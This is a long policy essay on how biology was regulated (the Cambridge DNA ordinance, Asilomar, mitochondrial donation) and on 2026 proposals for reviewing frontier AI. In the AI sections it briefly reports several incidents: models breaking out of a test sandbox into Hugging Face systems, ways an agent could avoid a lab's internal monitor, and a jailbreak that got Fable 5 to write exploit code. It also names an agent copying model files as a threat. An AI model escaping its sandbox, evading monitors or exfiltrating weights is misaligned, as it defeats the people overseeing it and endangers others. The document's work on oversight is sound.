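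The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made NIH's Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened host of at least grade EK2. Laboratories had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to detect any that had colonized workers' intestines. A new city committee reviewed all proposals and visited laboratories. Violators risked fines of $200 a day and closure.

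The ordinance also banned any experiment for which NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Under NIH's 1976 table, that ruled out cloning unsorted fragments of human DNA. When Walter Gilbert's Harvard team needed a P4 laboratory for its work on human insulin in 1978, it could not legally have used one in Cambridge even if Harvard had built one. If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change.

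The board's deliberation led the city to stop some experiments within its borders and change the conditions for others. It also delayed P3 work by about six months, though Harvard was still planning its laboratory and could not have started everything at once. The controversy displaced at least one researcher. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York, according to Gizmodo, and went on to develop important methods for isolating genes.

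Companies came to Cambridge anyway. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that in 1981, after the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans to move there, the council voted 8 to 1 to extend the rules to private firms, which had to share the cost of enforcement. Biogen opened its laboratory soon afterward. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance unexpectedly created a good environment for business and helped anchor the industry. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler explains that clear rules gave lenders and property developers the confidence to make long-term investments.

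This argument is plausible, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies under many different rules. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a strict local law with public support did not drive the industry away.

The board had real influence because the council could close laboratories and had halted the research while it waited for the board's answer. The board's question was also narrow enough to settle in a few months. Park and Thacher, who wrote for a radical science magazine, admired the board but regretted that it could not consider who would profit from genetic engineering or what people would use it for. They also warned that the board's independence had depended on a city manager willing to choose independent members, and that other cities could not count on having one.

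### The case against Asilomar

The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had also kept their question narrow, treating recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. But they chose the question themselves, and most of those who answered it wanted to do the experiments. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, argues that this gets democracy wrong. As *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarizes his view, a society should decide together what a technology is for, instead of leaving its direction to the people who stand to profit.

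According to a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, scientists' self-regulation may have won public acquiescence and protected their autonomy in the short run, but "ultimately it has engendered reactive distrust". When experts decide which risks count before involving anyone else, other people can only accept the result or protest.

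Defenders of Asilomar reply that the work was urgent and technical. Paul Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it focused on plausible risks that experts could address. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan biologist, told NPR that leaving the matter to experts was appropriate in 1975, when very few people could do the research (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025).

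The Cambridge board's example weakens the argument that public deliberation is too slow. The board reported less than five months after its members were announced, while NIH took sixteen months after Asilomar to issue its Guidelines. The argument that the public lacks expertise is stronger, because the board started with NIH's containment rules and would have struggled to write them itself. But it could judge whether the city should accept a P3 laboratory without knowing how to design one.

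The claim that Asilomar caused distrust is harder to test. Vietnam, Watergate and the Tuskegee study had already damaged trust in institutions by 1976. Robert Neer, who later chaired Cambridge's biohazards committee, recalled that residents saw the scientists' willingness to pause as a sign that the work must be dangerous. Some of the distrust may therefore have come from the scientists' candor about the risks rather than from their control of the agenda.

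Weeks before the 1975 meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that if the news had come out then, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. In 2000, participants at a follow-up meeting, including many of the original organizers, agreed that the 1975 model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong.

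About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The organizers invited young researchers, social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous populations as well as biologists. Imperiale now believes that researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward. Cobb's main lesson is that no technology is inevitable, because its development depends on what powerful people and institutions choose to fund. He adds that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, because after that it is too late to do much to restrict it.

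The wider membership made agreement more difficult. In 1975 the participants had one limited aim and could vote on it. The 2025 participants published 27 nonbinding "entreaties", each needing support from only about a tenth of those present. They hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although the organizers had explicitly proposed it as a topic, and they did not debate editing human embryos. A meeting can include many more people and still affect research less if it has no specific decision to make.

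### Consulting the public on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply energy to cells, and a woman with faulty ones can pass a serious disease to her children. Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. The technique changes the DNA that a daughter may pass on, and British law did not allow doctors to use it.

In 2012 the government asked HFEA to find out what the public thought. HFEA held workshops where small groups learned about the techniques and discussed them. It also ran an opinion survey, open meetings, a patient focus group and an online questionnaire. In March 2013 it told ministers that the public generally supported the treatment if it was safe enough and properly regulated. Opposition was stronger in the questionnaire, which anyone could answer, than in the workshops. People may have become more favorable as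 they learned more, or committed opponents may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire.

In February 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to permit mitochondrial donation. Scientists already had permission to study the techniques in the laboratory, so the main change was that doctors could use them to start pregnancies. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and in July 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight babies.

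It is hard to say how much of this was due to the consultation, because expert panels had also reviewed the safety evidence, and patients and scientists had campaigned for the change. But members of Parliament could point to evidence that people who had studied the question did not generally reject the treatment. Public deliberation does not always produce caution, and scientists who expect it only to obstruct them overlook this case, in which it probably helped.

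### Public panels on AI

AI researchers held their own version of Asilomar in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference center, where they agreed on 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan argue that this invitation-only process restricted public involvement and strengthened the industry's control over its own governance. That criticism applies less to the institute's later work, since in a 2023 letter it asked governments to impose a moratorium if labs would not pause.

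In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and its partners ran two citizens' juries of 18 people each. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts and considered whether an AI system should be less accurate if that made its decisions easier to explain. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, and cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator used the findings in its guidance for organizations, which was not legally binding.

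Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss Europe's approach to AI. They produced messages for policymakers. Negotiators had already reached political agreement on the European Union's AI Act, so it was too late for the panel to change the law's main terms, though it could still hope to influence later policy.

AI companies have run larger exercises. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles that overlapped by about half with its own, and trained a small experimental model on them. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's principles and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the research, on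 respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models, but did not adopt the full set. The exercise was closer to consultation than to deliberation, because participants mostly voted on short statements and did not hear witnesses.

The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries for online discussions of chatbots. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and put questions to experts, and the organizers polled them before and after. Majorities in every country thought a chatbot should be able to draw on a user's past conversations if it told the user. Meta had not committed to following the results. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1,000 people in different countries judge chatbot answers. It compared their preferences with its written rules for its models, decided which suggestions to accept, and changed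 some of the rules.

None of these exercises bound a company or a government. They led to some changes in how chatbots behave, but the companies chose the questions, which were mostly about the chatbots' answers and personalization. The companies did not ask participants whether to train a more powerful model or how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable. No lab held back a model while it waited for a panel's answer, as Harvard and MIT had to do with their experiments in 1976.

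### Warnock as a model for AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, argues in her book *AI Needs You* (2024) that democracies have managed powerful technologies before and can do so again. One of her main examples is the Warnock Committee, which brought together people of different professions and beliefs under a chair from outside the field. The committee drew a clear moral line and proposed a practical way to enforce it. Harding argues that the resulting certainty encouraged investment in British life sciences, contrary to the common claim that regulation kills innovation.

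Others have proposed repeating the process within biology. Hammond-Browning calls for a new committee of the same kind to consider artificial wombs and other reproductive technologies. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* notes that in 2023 *The Guardian* called for one on embryo models.

The most obvious difficulty for AI is that deliberation is slow. The Warnock process took eight years from the committee's appointment to the law. Eight years before the end of 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, an early language model that often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. A committee that started then would have reported on a technology that barely resembles today's. Governments could shorten the process by imposing temporary rules while a committee works, as Cambridge did, but they would need the political will to halt or restrict AI labs before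 anyone knows what the committee will recommend.

Warnock's committee also had an easier limit to set. The 14-day limit did not stop anything scientists could do at the time, while a meaningful limit on frontier models would immediately cost some of the world's richest companies money. British embryologists wanted legislation partly to protect themselves from private prosecutions and disruption by opponents. AI labs would also welcome some kinds of certainty, but they have more to lose from a strict law and far more money to spend lobbying against it.

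The Warnock Committee made recommendations for the United Kingdom alone, because countries had different moral traditions and were at different stages of policy. That was reasonable for embryo research, since a laboratory abroad that broke the British limit posed no danger to people in Britain. But a dangerous AI model trained abroad could harm people in Britain, however carefully a British committee had deliberated.

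Harding's economic argument has the same weakness as the one about Cambridge. British fertility medicine and life sciences grew under the 1990 Act, but Britain also had leading scientists and a national health service, and no one can observe how the industry would have grown under a looser law. Still, the two cases make it hard to argue that strict rules always drive an industry away.

The committee's separation of facts from values would be useful for AI even if its timetable were not. How likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon is largely a factual question, which sixteen thoughtful people from different professions have no special ability to answer. A lab's engineers have no special authority to decide how large a risk a company may impose on everyone else, and for what benefits, because that is a question of value. A public panel could recommend an answer to the value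 question in months, as the Cambridge board did, if technical reviewers supplied the risk estimates and a government agreed in advance to act on the recommendation or publicly explain why not.

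## Proposed review bodies for frontier AI

A public panel that judged how much risk AI labs may impose would need technical reviewers independent of the labs. Several groups already test frontier models, but no American statute generally requires a lab to get approval before it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who would review the models, who would pay, and what could be done about a bad result.

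### Who reviews frontier models now

The main government reviewer in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers that let it test models before release for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This testing began under President Biden.

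On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that expanded voluntary early government access to AI models. Companies can now give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests as part of the program, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls "voluntary in form".

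Outsiders know little about how the program works. The White House showed an outline of its testing framework to a few technology companies but did not publish the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that made the request, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint gives no examples, but if the claim is right, the officially voluntary program is not voluntary in practice.

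CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

State laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state. None of the three laws requires a developer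 to get approval before releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models exceed its compute threshold. They must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing, but the Act does not require a license before release.

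During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported this to the European Commission's AI Office. But OpenAI also disclosed the incident publicly, so its report to the Office is weak evidence that the law would make a company report an incident it wanted to hide.

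The newest reviewers work inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

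In an earlier test of such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Pre-release testing would probably have missed this problem. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, but the reviewers had no power to make it do so, and no US law obliges either company to keep its assessors.

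### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave selected cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered transfers to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

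The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

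Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

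The directive delayed the model's use and changed its safeguards. If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive probably did not make anyone safer, but most of the public evidence comes from the company. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time.

Speed was the directive's one clear merit. If the model had been about to help someone attack a power grid, an order that worked within hours would have been far better than one that took months. But nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet or what it had to do to get the order lifted. The US and British governments and private testers had all helped to probe Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the model was still recalled three days after it, while competing models that could do the same things stayed on sale.

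Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly. The article also reports speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. No one has shown that this was the motive, but a secret order against a single company leads people to suspect it anyway, and the company has no public record that could confirm or dispel the suspicion.

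When the models returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while its newest product was off the market. Even so, it did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

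### A standards body funded by industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Hassabis says the AI body would probably get most of its money from industry, so that it could hire leading experts and afford large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

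A model would come under review if it scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks, regardless of how much computing power its developer used. This would catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. But the review could not begin before training, because there would be no model to test.

At first, labs would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so labs could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US.

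The voluntary stage would add little to the June executive order. The proposal's new elements would be secure funding and, eventually, the power to keep a model off the market. Hassabis gives no date for the second stage and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Labs that pay for the body and help write its tests would have some influence over the timing and that decision.

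### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The same day, Baeza Garcia reported on another House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

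The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by its training compute, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government.

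The IVO judges both whether the framework is good enough and whether the lab complies with it. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. This requires a private auditor to make a value judgment as well as a technical one, since reasonable people can disagree about how much medical progress would justify a small chance of an epidemic.

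If an IVO finds, for example, that a lab's monitoring would miss an AI agent copying the lab's model files to an outside computer, it sends its report to the lab and the Commerce Department at the same time. The lab has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. By day 30, the lab must send Commerce a full response and publish a redacted version of the report. Commerce can see the original and review redactions that officials consider too broad.

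The lab may keep using the model throughout. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or not reporting. It does not directly penalize a lab for leaving a problem unfixed, although Commerce could write rules that require corrective action.

If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The lab can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to federal court. Violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

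This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably rule out another Fable directive on those grounds, but an official might still argue that an export order served some other national security purpose.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would give up rules that are in force or soon will be, while the federal replacement would take time. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large labs would have up to a year after it licensed the first available IVO to hire one. That deadline could easily fall a year and a half after the law passed.

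Congress is unlikely to pass the FRONTIER Act this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and have shown more interest in AI rules, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though the White House may still resist. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting a separate bill in September. Disagreements with Anthropic had put that bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl headline relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

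### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has proposed several versions of a federal law. On June 10, two days before the Fable directive, it asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that government and industry should work together to ensure evaluators have enough money and access.

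The June framework makes the federal government responsible for licensing evaluators. It also says that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law (Anthropic, 2026).

On October 16, Politico published a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates compared it unfavorably with the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

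In his November essay, Amodei again asked for stronger measures: a waiting period between models, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. These are principles, and the October draft shows how much a company's principles can change when it turns them into legal text. If officials had to prove imminent catastrophe before blocking training, they could rarely block it, because such proof is seldom available from a half-trained model.

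### Government examiners

The August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have government examiners do all the auditing at first, on the grounds that no healthy market for private AI auditors exists. They would test models and inspect each lab's safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The rules would apply to any developer that had begun training a model meant to use at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

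Private verifiers could join later, one risk area at a time, if officials certified that there were enough good ones. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the lab would both examine the lab. In the third, the lab would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Government examiners would do some of the work in every phase, partly so they could check the private verifiers' results. Only the government could decide whether a lab's framework was adequate.

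Labs would pay the verifiers' fees into a fund that the regulator runs. A verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one lab, and verifiers would have to rotate.

In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

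The blueprint would let states set stricter rules, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The blueprint covers how to keep reviewers independent in more detail than most proposals do, but it depends on Congress paying for a large staff of scarce experts.

### An international authority

National rules cannot stop a lab in another country. *Governance of Superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could begin implementing parts of this voluntarily.

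An international forum, which Altman has also proposed, would be easier to create. It could help countries agree on tests and share warnings, but it could stop a model only if a member government had that power under its own law. It would therefore supplement a national reviewer.

| Proposal | Trigger | Reviewer and payer | Timing | Lever | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Benchmark scores | Private body under federal oversight; mostly industry money | Up to 30 days before release | None at first; later, access to the US market | Proposal |
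| FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with duties rising by revenue and spending | Licensed IVO that the lab hires | Reports at least every six months | Fines; emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | In the House; lapses January 3 unless passed |
| Anthropic's proposals | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, plus revenue or research spending (June version) | Outside evaluators; funding from government and industry | Before release; during training in Amodei's plan | Power to block; in the October draft, only through a court | Principles, and a draft that Anthropic said it would revise |
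| Altman's international authority (2023 version) | Capability or computing power | International inspectors; no payer named | Ongoing inspection | Limits on deployment | Proposal |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million a year on training | Government examiners; later also verifiers paid through a common fund | Continuous | Penalties; 72-hour orders that a court can extend | Proposal |

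### Reaching models before release

Hassabis's tests and the June executive order apply mainly to release. A lab could use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, before either applied. Hassabis suggests that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown among labs if necessary, but he doesn't explain how.

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs must assess internal use, large labs must report on its risks about every three months, and the Secretary can suspend it. The Secretary can also suspend development, but labs don't need approval to start a training run. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation treats internal use as a form of deployment, so the same standards apply. It also requires quarterly reports on how much of a lab's research is done by AI systems, and a special report within four business days of any major change. Amodei's plan is the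 most explicit about blocking training.

State laws provide some information about internal use but no power to stop it. The Fable directive did restrict internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, but it would have let American employees keep using them.

### Auditors paid by the labs

Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab chooses and pays the organization that judges it. Commercial IRBs have a similar conflict of interest, but it is more acute for a verifier that has only a handful of possible clients and can't easily risk losing one.

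Supporters think licensing and competition will keep the verifiers honest. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the bill draws on private expertise and capacity that the government lacks, while Commerce sets the licensing criteria. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results. The bill has some such safeguards. Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified prove unsafe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the lab ignored its advice. Reports go to Commerce and the lab at the same time, so a lab cannot have a bad one changed before Commerce sees it.

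These safeguards are useful, but revoking a license after a disaster is too late to prevent it. Competition also helps only if labs want the strictest verifier, and a lab in a hurry may prefer the most lenient one. The bill weakens another deterrent by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to show willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an IVO would not be liable for carelessness alone. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter such a risky business. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow limited protection while government examiners do the main checking, but would reduce it once the public depended on the private verifiers.

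Having the government assign the verifier is probably the best of the proposed remedies. A common fund does little to reduce the verifier's financial dependence on the lab if the lab still chooses who gets the money.

### Political misuse of a veto

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop, or threaten to stop, a harmless one that belongs to a political opponent. This has been a practical concern since the Fable directive. The FRONTIER Act addresses it through written findings, time limits, a hearing and court review.

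However, it defines the danger loosely. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. The Secretary could read this to cover any model that carries such a risk today, even if no disaster is close. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement, so a political appointee could overrule the technical staff.

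The risk of abuse would remain even if the power were removed, because officials have already found a substitute in export law. A narrow statute with a public record would constrain them more than the present arrangement does. Requiring the technical agency's agreement, or a published explanation when the Secretary acts without it, would also help.

### Entrenchment of large labs

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that rules a rich lab can easily afford will keep smaller competitors out, and that labs that help write the tests will design them around their own products. A 30-day delay also hurts a new company more than an established one if the new company's investors are waiting for its first product.

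Most of the proposals exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs an IVO only if it spends at least $10 billion in three years, and the fees would be tiny compared with that spending. Hassabis would exempt startups and universities whose models are below the frontier. The entrenchment argument is therefore stronger against his proposal to let leading labs fund the reviewer and help design its tests than against review in general.

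High thresholds, by contrast, can leave dangerous models unreviewed. A developer that spends $9 billion could build a model as dangerous as its rivals' and never need an IVO. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could restore review of dangerous models that fall below them as training becomes more efficient.

### Staff and money

A reviewer with too few staff may approve models by default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the capacity to keep up with testing.

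*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would run the system. The bill's text supports this. Its fee provision charges labs for the cost of the registry, but not for the cost of licensing and supervising IVOs.

Oversight is manageable because there are few frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If each lab reported every six months, there would be only ten regular reports a year. Each might take a large team to review, but an agency could staff that work more easily than the federal government can staff its oversight of thousands of IRBs. Offering competitive salaries would be harder, since the same experts could earn far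 more at a lab. Hassabis proposes industry funding, and Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of the national laboratories.

### Constitutional limits on approval rules

The president cannot create a general licensing system for AI by executive order without authority from Congress. That may be why the June order is voluntary and why the Fable directive relied on an export law. Congress would also face limits in creating such a system.

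Requiring licenses for frontier AI models could raise free speech objections in the United States. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required an export license before he could publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. A developer might still use similar arguments against a vague license requirement, particularly one that prevented it from publishing a model's files.

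The government would reply that it was regulating what a model does, not what anyone says. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. By that reasoning, a rule about helping people make weapons or break into computers is more likely to survive a challenge than a rule about a chatbot's opinions. Limits on training and internal use should be even easier to defend, since the lab is not publishing anything. No higher court has settled how these principles apply to AI models.

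A private body also may not exercise government power without supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found on that basis that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposes would face the same challenge if its failing grade alone kept a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs are less exposed to that challenge because they report and refer, while the Commerce Secretary makes the binding decision.

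The procedure for issuing an order could matter as much as the power to issue one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof. If courts treated the release of a model as speech, the 72-hour order in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would come close to meeting that test, because officials must seek a judge's approval or let the order lapse. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days, and the lab has to start any challenge, which makes the order easier to use in an emergency than the 72-hour order but harder to defend in court.

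## Whether biology's record applies to frontier AI

People who propose review for AI often cite biology without spelling out the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), for example, offers the Asilomar conference as evidence that high-risk research can proceed under careful controls without sacrificing scientific progress. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Review constrained risky biology.
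2. It did so under certain conditions.
3. Frontier AI meets those conditions.
4. So similar review would constrain frontier AI.

The first premise is at least partly true, since British embryo law and NIH's 1976 Guidelines both stopped or changed some research. The second is ambiguous, because a condition may have been necessary for review to work or only present when it did. If review also worked without a condition, it doesn't matter whether AI has it. There are too few cases to tell with confidence which conditions were necessary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Still, six conditions come up often enough to be worth testing.

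### An experiment and a general model

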